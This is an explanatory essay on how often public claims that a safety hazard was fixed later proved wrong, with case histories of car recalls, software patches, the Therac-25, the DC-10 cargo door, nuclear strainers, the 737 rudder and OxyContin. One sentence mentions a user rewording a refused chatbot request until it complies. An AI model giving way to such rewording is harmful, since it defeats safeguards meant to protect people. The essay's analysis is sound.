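# How often public claims that a safety problem was solved later proved wrong

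## What a claim that a problem is solved asserts, and when it counts as wrong

A safety claim is a public statement by a developer, manufacturer or regulator that a named hazard is gone or has been reduced to a stated level. Carmakers make such claims when they recall a model for repair, software companies when they patch a program to close a security hole, and AI developers when they retrain a model to stop it giving out dangerous instructions.

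There is no single rate at which claims that a safety problem was solved later prove wrong. Car repairs and software patches fail for different reasons and at different speeds. People disagree about what an announcement promised, and therefore about whether a later accident contradicts it. Some published figures give the share of fixes that failed, while others give the share of new attacks or accidents that trace back to a failed fix, and the two can differ widely for the same set of fixes.

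A claim that a safety problem is solved is hard to judge partly because people understand "safe" differently. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of the harm combined with its severity. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe product still carries some risk. The guide warns that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and it advises writers to name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". A claim that something is safe now can be checked only if it specifies a hazard, a scope (which products, in what use), a fix, some evidence that the fix works, and a period over which it should hold.

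### The parts of a claim

Ford's October 2018 recall of 1,282,596 Focus cars in the United States has all of these parts, though Ford did not spell out every one. The hazard was a valve in the fuel-vapour system that could stick open and create enough vacuum to deform the plastic fuel tank. The engine could then stall on the road. The scope was model years 2012 to 2018 with two types of 2.0-litre engine, built before certain dates. The fix was new software for the engine's control computer, which "will detect a malfunctioning canister purge valve" and prevent the vacuum. Dealers would install the software, inspect the valve and replace it if it was faulty.

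A claim like this needs tests showing that the software catches a stuck valve, and service records or inspections showing that each car received the software. The period the claim covers is harder to determine, because Ford's sentence about the software gives no time limit. A literal reader would take it to cover the life of the car.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the fact that an observer can see a system fail, but no observation shows that it never will. If a claim that a fix suffices has no time limit, one failure can refute it, but no number of years without failure can prove it. If the claim is instead "no stalls from this cause within five years", somebody can confirm it by waiting five years.

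Engineers in dangerous industries set out their safety claims in a document called a safety case, which Britain formally introduced for its nuclear industry in 1965. According to the standard definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies to advanced AI, a safety case is a structured argument with evidence that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". AI developers do not always limit their claims to a particular application and environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only within defined boundaries. A bounded claim is harder to prove wrong, but it is less useful to anyone who uses the product outside those boundaries. Even a good safety case typically leaves some residual doubt, as *Assessing confidence in frontier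 AI safety cases* (2025) points out, so a failure does not prove that the developer was careless or lying.

Some claims have unstated limits. *SoK* (2024), a paper on guarantees in software security, describes one such case. Researchers had proved mathematically that information could flow through the storage of seL4, an operating-system core, only as the security policy permits. Five years later Spectre, a weakness in the processor itself, violated that property. The proof covered only the software and assumed that the processor behaved as modelled. The claim was wrong if users had heard that information cannot leak, but not if they had heard that the proof applied only to a processor that behaves as modelled.

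### How a claim fails

A safety claim counts as failed if later evidence shows that the same hazard was still present within the claimed scope. Claims can fail in several ways, which call for different remedies.

The fix may be incomplete, removing some instances of the hazard and leaving others. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used logging component, had to revisit a security hole they had just patched. Grabowski (2021), in *CVE-2021-45046*, announced that the fix "was incomplete in certain non-default configurations", so users who had changed particular settings were still open to attack.

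Or an attacker may find a bypass, a way to trigger the original hazard after the fix, usually by slightly changing the original trigger. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, defines a correct patch as one that no longer allows any exploitation of the flaw, and a comprehensive patch as one that applies the correction everywhere it is needed, covering all the variants. A patch is complete only if it is both. Stone, who worked at Google's security team Project Zero, found that software makers often block only the path that the sample attack used.

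A flaw can remain exploitable after repeated patches. In September 2019 defenders caught attackers exploiting a memory flaw in JScript, an old component of Internet Explorer. Microsoft issued a patch, but the demonstration attack still worked on the patched browser. A second patch followed in November. By January 2020 attackers had a new version that differed little from the September one except in how the code referred to its own inputs. Google's analysts attributed these attacks, and an earlier one from 2018, to a single actor.

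Sometimes a problem is recorded as fixed when nobody has carried out the fix. In a July 2026 filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V369* (2026), Ford told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, that 257,868 of the Focus cars might lack the 2018 software although its records listed them as repaired. The figure is an upper limit because it includes cars whose software Ford could not confirm from its records. Carscoops' *Ford's Recalling A Quarter-Million Cars Because It Can't Recall If It Fixed* (2026) attributes the error to Ford's switch from one dealer service tool to another. An audit of two other Ford recalls, also reported to NHTSA, found the right software in 94.1% and 86.1% of the cars recorded as repaired. The false claim was the "repaired" entry, so none of this counts against the software, which may work perfectly in every car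 that has it.

When a fix creates a new hazard, the claim that the problem was solved fails only if it was broad enough to cover that hazard. Otherwise, a serious study records the hazard separately, as a harm of the fix. ISO/IEC tells drafters to take care that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one. As an invented example, suppose Ford's software had protected the fuel tank by shutting the engine down in traffic. This would have disproved a claim that the car would no longer stall, but not a claim about the tank alone.

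### Later trouble that leaves the claim standing

Many problems with a repaired product don't contradict what its maker said. If the headlamps of a repaired Focus go out, that isn't evidence against the claim about the valve. Real cases are seldom this clear. In September 2023, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Focus recall after 98 owners had complained of failing valves. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), some of the cars had already been repaired, and others had never been part of the recall. Only complaints about repaired cars can count against the fix. The rest suggest a different mistake, that Ford recalled too few cars.

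The end of that inquiry is more debatable. Ford offered to replace the valve itself, which could still make a car hesitate or stall at low speeds, according to ABC News' *Government regulators close investigation into Ford Focus recalls*. NHTSA closed the inquiry and, in a summary that CarComplaints reprinted, called what remained a "much different and significantly less severe problem". On that view, the 2018 claim was not proved wrong. But the part was the same, and stalling was the danger Ford had described in 2018. The claim failed if the hazard is defined as the valve making the car stall, but not if it is defined as vacuum deforming the tank. Anyone who counts failures has to settle the definition before looking at the outcomes.

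A recurrence also proves little when the maker promised only an improvement. Suppose a company announces that a new part cuts stalls from ten a year per 10,000 cars to five (invented figures). One stall would not refute that claim, but a rate well above five would. If the company said only "fewer stalls", it named no level, so there is no safety claim here that could prove wrong.

A claim that a measure improves safety can be hard to disprove, even with data. Herley gives reasons why finding no difference between protected and unprotected users may not settle the matter. The measure may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier way in for now. Or the harm may be so rare, affecting one user in a million per year, that a comparison would need millions of people over several years. Herley proposes stating in advance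 the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and the two groups still fare alike, the claim is false.

### Base rates and denominators

The base rate of failure is the share of all claims of a given kind that later failed. It is the natural starting point for judging a new claim, before adjusting for that claim's particulars. Calculating it requires a denominator, the total number of claims or fixes of that kind, which is the figure most often missing.

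In a hypothetical example, software companies release 1,000 patches and 60 of them fail, a base rate of 6%. Investigators later catch 40 attacks and find that 16 of them, or 40%, exploit a failed patch. Both figures are true and describe the same patches, yet a newspaper could run either under the headline "how often patches fail".

The 6% is the probability that a given patch fails, while the 40% is the probability that a given attack comes through a failed patch. Researchers get the first from follow-up studies, which track a set of fixes to see how many fail. They get the second from backward tracing, which starts from new failures and counts how many go back to an earlier, inadequate fix. Stone used backward tracing to find that 6 of the 24 previously unknown holes under attack in 2020 were closely related to publicly disclosed ones.

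Nobody can calculate the 6% from the 40% alone. The other 24 attacks in the example used fresh holes, so the 40% depends partly on how many fresh holes attackers happened to find. With 120 more attacks of that kind, the share would drop to 16 in 160, or 10%, even though the patches were no better. The 40% also doesn't depend on the total number of patches. If the companies had released 10,000 patches with the same 60 failures, the base rate would be 0.6%, and failed patches would still account for 40% of the attacks. Backward tracing also misses every failed patch that no attacker used. It provides good evidence that bad patches do harm, but little about how common they are.

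Follow-up studies are also distorted, because they don't count failures that nobody looks for. Ford discovered its missing software because staff asked for an audit in 2024, six years after the recall began. The company knew of no accident that would have prompted one. Without the audit, those cars would still have been counted as successful repairs. The problem is worse for security researchers, who can list only the attacks that somebody detected, because attackers try to avoid detection.

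Recent fixes have also had little time to fail. If the 60 bad patches come to light evenly over three years, a researcher who counts after one year will find 20 and report a failure rate of 2%, rather than the 6% they would report after three years. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the follow-up.

Famous cases make failed fixes seem more common than they are. People remember Log4j because the vulnerability was serious and the first patch was incomplete, but they have no reason to remember a patch that held. The press selects stories in the same way. Carscoops presented the Focus story as an exception, noting that most of Ford's recalls concern newly discovered defects. Someone who collects the cases that come to mind will have a long list of failures but won't know the total number of claims, which is needed to calculate a rate. Undetected and recent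 failures make the measured rate too low, but there is no reason to expect this error to cancel the exaggeration from famous cases.

### Hazards with and without an opponent

Some hazards, such as metal fatigue, involve no adversary who responds when a fix is announced. Fixes for these hazards can still fail. *Owners Report Their GM 6.2L V8s Are Still Failing Even After Recall* (Hughes, August 2026) described continuing reports of engine failure after General Motors had repaired or replaced many of its recalled truck engines. But if the parts and the driving stay the same, the failure rate in the first thousand repaired engines is a fair guide to the next thousand, because no one is searching for the engines' weak spot.

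Passing a test against last year's attacks is weak evidence that a system will withstand this year's, because attackers search for flaws. If only one input in a million triggers a flaw, ordinary users will rarely hit it and a tester who tries 10,000 random inputs will probably miss it, but an attacker who knows the input can trigger it every time. A fix can also help attackers by showing where the flaw was, and exploiting a neighbouring flaw may require changing only a line or two of code. Stone (2022) found that four of the previously unknown flaws exploited in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that attackers had used in 2021.

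How hard opponents try depends on what they can gain, so it would be a mistake to treat them as all-powerful. Herley objects to the assumption that attackers will do everything they are able to do, because adapting usually takes effort. He mentions using a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident.

The same product can face both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. A chatbot might give the wrong dose to a patient who asked in good faith, or a user might keep rewording a refused request until the chatbot complies. A developer who re-runs a fixed list of test questions after a fix learns a fair amount about the first problem but much less about the second.

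## Case histories: three machines declared fixed that failed again

The three case histories below come from medicine, aviation and nuclear power. Each covers a single hazard from the first failure through the announced fix to the next failure, and examines why the fix did not work. None of the failures involved an attacker. Whatever made each fix fail was already present when the maker or the regulator declared the problem solved, and someone could in principle have found it.

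### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built it, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

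The machine could treat with electrons or with X-rays. Electron treatment used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a target to make X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed most of them. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable, which the computer rotated to suit the treatment. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror that let the operator line up the patient with ordinary light, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The danger was that the strong beam would come on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

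Earlier machines had interlocks, electrical or mechanical devices that kept the beam off unless the parts were in position. AECL left much of that job to software on the Therac-25. In March 1983 the company drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a machine can reach a dangerous state, with a probability for each. The analysis left out programming errors, as Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices*. AECL put the chance of "Computer selects wrong energy" at one in a hundred billion without justifying the number.

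The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not.

The second accident happened seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario. On 26 July the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment, and its display showed no dose. Therac-25s often stopped for trivial reasons, so it was standard practice to press the key to proceed. The operator did so four times before the machine suspended the treatment altogether. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single dose.

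AECL could not reproduce the fault. Its engineers suspected that one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position to the computer had briefly failed. When they wired in such failures, they found that one wrong signal could give the computer an ambiguous position reading, and that the plunger that locked the turntable could engage when the turntable was well out of place. They changed the position code so that any one switch could fail without making the reading ambiguous, and they added a software check that the turntable was moving when it should be.

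In September 1985 AECL told hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, and that users could return to normal operation. But in its final report on the incident to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL wrote that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". Its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the microswitch had been inconclusive.

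The modification was reasonable for the weaknesses the engineers had found, but they had never shown that one of those weaknesses caused the overdose. Others asked for protection that would work whatever the cause. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended adding a turntable sensor independent of the computer, and the Canadian radiation regulator asked for the same thing. The regulator also wanted certain malfunctions to end a treatment instead of pausing it. AECL did not fit the sensor, and it responded to the second request by cutting the number of permitted retries from five to three.

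A hospital in Yakima, Washington, had its Therac-25 modified in early September. In December a woman treated there developed a striped reddening on her hip. The staff suspected her heating pad, but an X-ray showed that its wires did not match the stripes. They wrote to AECL, which replied that no malfunction of the machine and no operator error could have produced the damage. The hospital's physicist later explained, in a passage that Leveson and Turner reprint, that the staff had not believed in an overdose because of the claimed "five orders of magnitude". The claim itself therefore did some harm by leading competent people to dismiss the evidence against it.

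The two accidents in Tyler, Texas, finally exposed a cause. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also indicated that the patient had received too small a dose. She pressed the key to proceed. The patient died of the overdose five months later. AECL's engineers ran tests for a day, failed to reproduce the message, and reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction, and a second man received a fatal dose.

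This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54 at will, which depended on how fast she typed.

Once an operator had entered a prescription, the program took about eight seconds to set a series of magnets that bent the beam. It was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but it did so only while a marker in its memory was on, and the routine that timed the delay switched the marker off at the end of its first run, with more magnets still to set. The screen displayed any correction typed after that point, and a separate part of the program moved the turntable to match, but the part that set the beam did not register the change. At Tyler the turntable could therefore go to the electron position while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. The fault appeared only when the operator finished her correction within the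 eight seconds, which a practised typist would often do.

As a first remedy, AECL had hospitals remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the company's letter did not describe the defect or the danger, and demanded a full plan of correction. In September 1986 AECL told the agency that its plan improved safety "by many orders of magnitude" and virtually eliminated the possibility of lethal doses like those at Tyler.

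In January 1987 another patient at Yakima, due to receive 86 rads, received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000. A different programming error caused this overdose. While preparing a treatment, the program ran its set-up routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter could only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" just as this happened, with the mirror still in the beam's path, and the beam came on at full strength. AECL corrected the error by having the program write a fixed number into the counter on each pass instead of adding one.

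The second Yakima accident does not strictly refute AECL's claim of September 1986. The hospital had not yet received the changes in the plan, and an AECL manager said that they would have prevented the overdose. The accident is much stronger evidence against the claim of September 1985. Yakima's machine did have the microswitch modification, and the beam still fired with the turntable out of place, which the modification was meant to prevent. AECL could have defended a narrower claim, that the computer would now read the switches correctly. The computer may well have read them correctly in January 1987, but the program did not act on the reading.

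Leveson and Turner suggest that the factor of 100,000 may have come from combining the probability that a microswitch fails with the probability that the other interlocks fail too. Such a figure leaves out software errors, so it had no bearing on the later overdoses. Suppose, for illustration, that faulty switches cause one overdose in every million treatments and software errors cause ten. Making the switches 100,000 times safer nearly eliminates the one but leaves the ten, so the total risk to patients falls by only about 9%. AECL had calculated the improvement for one cause of overdoses and published it as the improvement in overall safety. As far as anyone can tell, the cause it left out was the larger one. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton accident as well, though nobody can now prove it.

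An older model, the Therac-20, provides something close to a controlled comparison. It had the same data-entry error that caused the Tyler deaths. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on it, the machine blew fuses whenever a new class began, because beginners edited their entries in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25, and the advice stood until August. The final plan added a circuit to cut the beam after a single excessive pulse and the independent turntable sensor that the Hamilton consultant had recommended in 1985. Ed Miller, the FDA official who oversaw much of this, wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software error but was confident that the new safety features would prevent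 catastrophic results. Unlike AECL's two claims, his could still be true if another bug were found. Engineers have not adopted such independent safeguards as widely as one might hope. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold while the cabin above was still under pressure, and part of the floor between them collapsed, damaging the cables that controlled the tail and the rear engine. The crew still landed the plane, and all 67 people on board survived.

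The door was designed to prevent this. Once the latches had closed fully, a set of pins slid into place to lock them. Until the pins were in, a small vent door was supposed to stay open so that the aircraft could not hold pressure, and the outside handle was not supposed to fold away. In *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described tests at the manufacturer in which a force of about 120 pounds on the handle bent the mechanism enough to shut the vent door and stow the handle with the pins still out. The Board believed that the same bending had also switched off the cockpit light that warned of an unlocked door.

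The Board recommended making it physically impossible to put the handle and vent door in their locked positions unless the pins were fully engaged. It also recommended installing vents between the cabin and the hold, so that the floor would survive if a door came off.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, drafted an airworthiness directive (an order that airlines must obey) but never released it. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, proposed sending out its own service bulletins instead, and the FAA agreed. *Debacle of the DC-10*, a 1979 article in Time, called this "a gentleman's agreement" and added that a cargo hatch had already blown off during certification tests in 1970. One bulletin specified a support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle, which made false locking harder but was less than the Board had asked for.

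The safety claim here was less bold than AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement. It came from the arrangement itself, which relied on the bulletins as a sufficient response to Windsor, and from the maintenance records, which certified each aircraft as modified. John Shaffer, who headed the FAA at the time, later said that a service bulletin was as effective as a directive. But Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* cited House subcommittee records indicating that several aircraft were still unmodified eight months after the bulletin.

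On 3 March 1974, nearly 21 months after Windsor, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. At about 11,000 feet the rear cargo door came off. The floor collapsed under a heavier load of seats and passengers than at Windsor, the control cables broke, and the aircraft crashed 77 seconds later. All 346 people on board died.

Investigators recovered the door and found no support plate, although McDonnell Douglas's records listed one as fitted before delivery. Three inspectors had signed for the work, Time reported, and the president of the company's Douglas division conceded that nobody had done it and that he had no explanation. The DC-10's lock pins were also out of adjustment, and a badly set switch let the cockpit warning light go out too early. Ford's records also wrongly listed cars as repaired, on a much larger scale and with no known deaths.

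It remains unclear how the ground handler closed the door, though he reported no difficulty. French investigators tested a door in the same condition and found that it would shut without unusual force, but the FAA suspects that someone pushed too hard, as at Windsor. If the French tests are more reliable, the missing plate mattered less and the faulty adjustment more.

The French commission thought that the FAA should have issued a binding order, and recommended directives whenever safety is at serious risk. The FAA doubts that an order would have saved the aircraft, because an airline told to fit the plate would have checked the records and found it listed as already fitted. That objection is sound only for an order to carry out the same bulletins. The FAA issued such an order three days after the crash, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) pointed out that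 it still fell short of what the Board had wanted in 1972. McDonnell Douglas had by then designed a "closed loop" lock that would keep the vent door open unless the latches were locked. It issued a bulletin for the lock in October 1973, more than four months before the crash, but the FAA had not made the lock compulsory. The FAA had also not required vents in the floor, which would have given the crew a better chance regardless of the state of the door or what the records showed.

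The FAA required the new lock later in March 1974. By December 1975 it had amended the original order four times, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975). By then it had also ordered stronger or better-vented floors in every wide-bodied airliner in service. It did not review the cargo doors of other airliners until 1989, after a Boeing 747 lost a door near Honolulu and nine passengers died. The NTSB blamed that accident on faulty wiring or a faulty switch, combined with weak locks, so it isn't evidence that the DC-10 repair failed.

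### Cooling strainers in nuclear plants

The strainer case differs from the other two in that the fix failed on paper, before it could fail in an accident.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. If a large pipe breaks, emergency pumps collect the spilled water from the bottom of the containment building and send it back through the reactor, for many hours if necessary. Strainers keep debris out of the pumps. But the jet from a broken pipe can tear insulation off nearby pipes, and the water carries the pieces to the strainers. If enough pieces collect there, the pumps no longer get water at sufficient pressure and the cooling fails. Spare pumps are little help if the same debris clogs their strainers.

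The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reassessed this danger from 1979 to 1985. In its entry for the issue, A-43, the commission wrote "RESOLVED". It issued new guidance and wrote to plant operators to explain the concern. It did not make existing plants rebuild their strainers, because it had concluded that the risk was too small to justify the work. If it later wanted to impose the new criteria on a plant replacing its insulation, it would treat this as a change to that plant alone.

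On 28 July 1992, debris partly plugged the strainers at Barsebäck 2, a boiling-water reactor in Sweden. The plant's safety analysis had concluded that the strainers would not need flushing for the first ten hours after a pipe break. The event invalidated that analysis, and the Swedish regulator kept Barsebäck 2 and four similar reactors shut until their owners could solve the problem. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-71* (1992), issued to American operators two months later, stated that the event was directly applicable to the study behind the commission's own decision.

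The NRC then started again, first with boiling-water reactors, which draw their emergency water from a large pool. *An overview of the BWR ECCS strainer blockage issues*, an NRC paper, lists Barsebäck among the sources of new understanding, along with strainer tests and inspections at the Perry plant in Ohio in 1992 and 1993. In 1996 the NRC decided that operating plants needed further action after all. It asked their owners to evaluate the strainers and, where necessary, modify the plant or the way they ran it. By 2001 it considered the matter settled for these reactors.

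That work found effects that the NRC had not considered in 1985, and they were also relevant to the other main type of American reactor, the pressurised-water reactor, which collects its emergency water in a sump on the containment floor. In 1996 the commission opened a new file on pressurised-water reactors, Generic Safety Issue 191, or GSI-191. *ECCS Strainer Blockage*, a presentation by an NRC engineer (Lehning, 2008), still gave the issue's dates as "1996 – Present", 23 years after the commission had marked the original issue as resolved.

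In 1985 the NRC judged the risk of clogged strainers too low to justify the cost of rebuilding, but it did not promise that strainers would never clog. One partly plugged strainer in Sweden could not refute that judgment about probability. The NRC changed its mind because it found that its understanding of how debris behaves was incomplete, which left its risk estimate unsupported, and it reversed its conclusion about whether plants needed to act.

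This case counts as one failure if we tally closed issues, but two if we tally reactor types, because the 1985 decision covered both types and the NRC reopened each separately. A tally by reactor type might also include one success, the boiling-water settlement of 2001.

### A fix that seems to have held

The Boeing 737 rudder case began in much the same way. A United Airlines 737 crashed in 1991 and a USAir 737 in 1994, and in 1996 the crew of an Eastwind Airlines 737 nearly lost control. Investigators came to believe that the hydraulic unit that moved the rudder could jam and swing it hard to one side, or move it opposite to the pilots' command. Boeing redesigned the unit, and the FAA required airlines to install the new one. In September 2000 the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, said that the known failure "appears to have been eliminated" (Aerospace Online, 2000).

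Most of the case histories above paused once a known fault had been corrected, but in this one the NTSB had asked for more. One of its 22 recommendations after the USAir crash was for a board of engineers to look for every way the 737's rudder system could fail. The FAA set up the board in May 1999, according to its *Findings and Recommendations*. The aviation journalists Learmount and Norris reported that the board found possible failures beyond those the redesigned unit had dealt with.

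The FAA was at first sceptical about redesigning the whole system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Orders Boeing to Redesign, Retrofit 737 Rudder Control*. It changed its position after the board reported. The new system has two independent valves driving two independent arms, and Lopez and Norris describe an additional mechanism that lets the pilots override a rudder jammed at full deflection. The redesign was meant to let the crew fly with ordinary skills after a single jam or breakage. In October 2002 the FAA issued a directive that replaced seven earlier ones and required the new system on every 737 registered in the United States. AIN's *737 owners have 6 years to install rudder control* (2002) gave the deadline as 12 November 2008. The FAA had estimated the cost at $182,000 per aircraft.

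The 737 redesign did not hold entirely as first installed. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737 Airplanes* (2007) superseded the 2002 order and added further actions for certain aircraft. But the FAA kept the new system and built on it, whereas the earlier remedies at Yakima and Paris failed completely.

The FAA ordered the 737's new rudder system before the first fix had failed, and Boeing designed it to survive failures beyond the one that investigators blamed for the crashes. The Therac-25 and the DC-10 got comparable protection only after a first fix had failed and more people had died. The new rudder system has two separate valves, which protect against a jam in either one, whatever the cause. The Therac-25's pulse-limiting circuit and the floor vents proposed for the DC-10 also protect against a failure regardless of its cause. Such fixes support a more modest safety claim,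 since nobody has to assert that they have found the last fault. But the 737 redesign was slow, with a deadline fourteen years after the USAir crash, and through much of that period 737s flew with a system that the NTSB's chairman said still posed an unacceptable risk.

### Mechanisms without frequencies

These histories are good evidence that a maker can repair a real flaw other than the one that hurt people, and that an aircraft can fly for months with a signed record of work that nobody did. One well-documented case is enough to establish either. We need the letters, rather than a count of cases, to learn how the Yakima staff came to rule out an overdose.

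These three histories can't show how often fixes fail, because each was written only after a second failure. The contrast with the 737 has a similar weakness, since the 737 was chosen because its fix succeeded. It is plausible that independent backups and a wider search for faults made the difference, and the engineering reasons are strong, but one success chosen this way can't rule out luck. A proper test would take a full list of fixes, sort them by design without knowing the results, and then check which ones lasted.

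The Therac-25 is the best-documented case, but even there it is impossible to say how many fixes failed. In 1985 AECL twice found a problem with the cursor-up key in the machine's service mode and twice believed that it had fixed it. Leveson and Turner could not determine whether this problem was an early sign of the error that killed two men at Tyler or was unrelated to it.

A search of official files for similar cases would not produce a rate either, because companies that fear lawsuits keep their mistakes to themselves and regulators hear about few of the rest. The FDA seems not to have learned of the Marietta overdose until after the accidents at Tyler, ten months later. Leveson and Turner cite a study by the US government's audit office which found that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

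## Case history: OxyContin and the claim of lower abuse

Unlike the Therac-25 and the DC-10's cargo door, OxyContin had safety features that many people wanted to defeat. Purdue Pharma launched the drug, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, in the United States in 1996 and made two claims about its abuse. The first relied on the tablet's slow release of oxycodone, and it no longer held once someone crushed the tablet. The second, made in 2010, relied on a tablet that was hard to crush. The narrow version of the second claim has mostly held up, but researchers have not found that fewer people died of overdoses as a result.

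### The 1996 label

An OxyContin tablet releases oxycodone over about twelve hours, so it has to contain a large amount. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) reports that each tablet contains 10 to 80 milligrams, compared with 2.5 to 10 for Percocet, another oxycodone painkiller. Purdue stated on the original label, as quoted by Patient Care Online, that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of the drug", meaning the likelihood that people will take it for its high.

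The idea was that a drug is less attractive to abusers if it enters the blood slowly. FDA officials initially believed this too, as Alpert, Powell and Pacula recount in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018). It may well be right about a tablet swallowed whole, but it was inferred from pharmacology, and a crushed tablet delivers its dose all at once.

In Purdue's own study, crushing a 10-milligram OxyContin tablet, stirring it in water and drawing the liquid through cotton into a syringe yielded about 68% of the oxycodone. Judge Jones listed the study among the facts that the company admitted in its criminal case, *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc* (2007). If an 80-milligram tablet yielded the same share, the syringe would hold about 54 milligrams, more than five times the oxycodone in the strongest Percocet tablet.

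The label's sentence would have been hard to prove wrong, because it gave no amount and no drug for comparison. Purdue's sales staff were less careful, telling some doctors that OxyContin was harder to extract for injection, that it had less potential for abuse than fast-acting opioids, and that it did not cause a "buzz". Some suggested using it to "weed out" addicts. Purdue's advertising also cited a report of only four addictions among 11,882 patients who had received an opioid. The report was a 100-word letter to a medical journal, according to Evans and colleagues, and it was not evidence about people who bought tablets to crush.

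Purdue changed OxyContin's label in July 2001 to address what Purdue Pharma (2019) called extensive abuse. The revised *OxyContin CII (Oxycodone HCl Controlled-Release) Tablets Package Insert* opened with a boxed warning that the drug had "an abuse liability similar to morphine". But in January 2003 the FDA warned Purdue that its advertisements in a medical journal left out the boxed warning's information on abuse and fatal risks, according to *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems* (Wolfe, 2020). Wolfe, a physician at the consumer group Public Citizen, was a critic of the company.

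In 2007, The Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted that some supervisors and employees had marketed the drug from December 1995 to June 2001 as less addictive, less subject to abuse and less likely to cause withdrawal than other painkillers. It agreed to pay $600 million. A prosecutor told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this equalled 90% of the profit on OxyContin during the offence. Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser charge that did not require them to have known about the misconduct.

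These admissions do not establish how much harm the false claims did. Jones noted that people who had sued Purdue over injuries had consistently failed to show that misbranding caused those injuries. In one case, the doctor testified that a better warning would not have changed the prescription.

Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to further felonies in November 2020. It admitted that it had misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to keep opioids off the black market and had made illegal payments to encourage prescriptions. Those offences came after the 2007 plea and did not concern the 1996 label.

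### The tablet that was hard to crush

The FDA approved a new version of OxyContin in April 2010. Purdue stopped shipping the old tablets on 5 August and began shipping the new ones four days later. The new tablet resists crushing, and in a little water it gradually forms a gel that is hard to push through a needle, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts. In tests, people who snorted the crushed new tablets liked them less than crushed old tablets or plain oxycodone powder.

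The change does not protect someone who swallows too many tablets. The FDA's outside advisers made that point before approval, and the agency required Purdue to study whether the change reduced misuse, addiction, overdose and death "in the community". Some users also got around it by baking or freezing the tablets or soaking them in solvents, though these methods probably took too much effort for most people. The change may also have created a new hazard. Knoa Pharma's *OxyContin (oxycodone hydrochloride) extended-release tablets, for oral use, CII* (2026), the drug's current label, lists reports of choking and of tablets stuck in the throat, possibly because the tablets swell.

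In April 2013 the FDA allowed Purdue to state on OxyContin's label that the tablet's properties "are expected to make abuse via injection difficult" and to reduce snorting (FDA, 2013). The agency had also reviewed data from real-world use, but it allowed only the laboratory and drug-liking studies on the label, according to Citeline's *OxyContin's Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible*.

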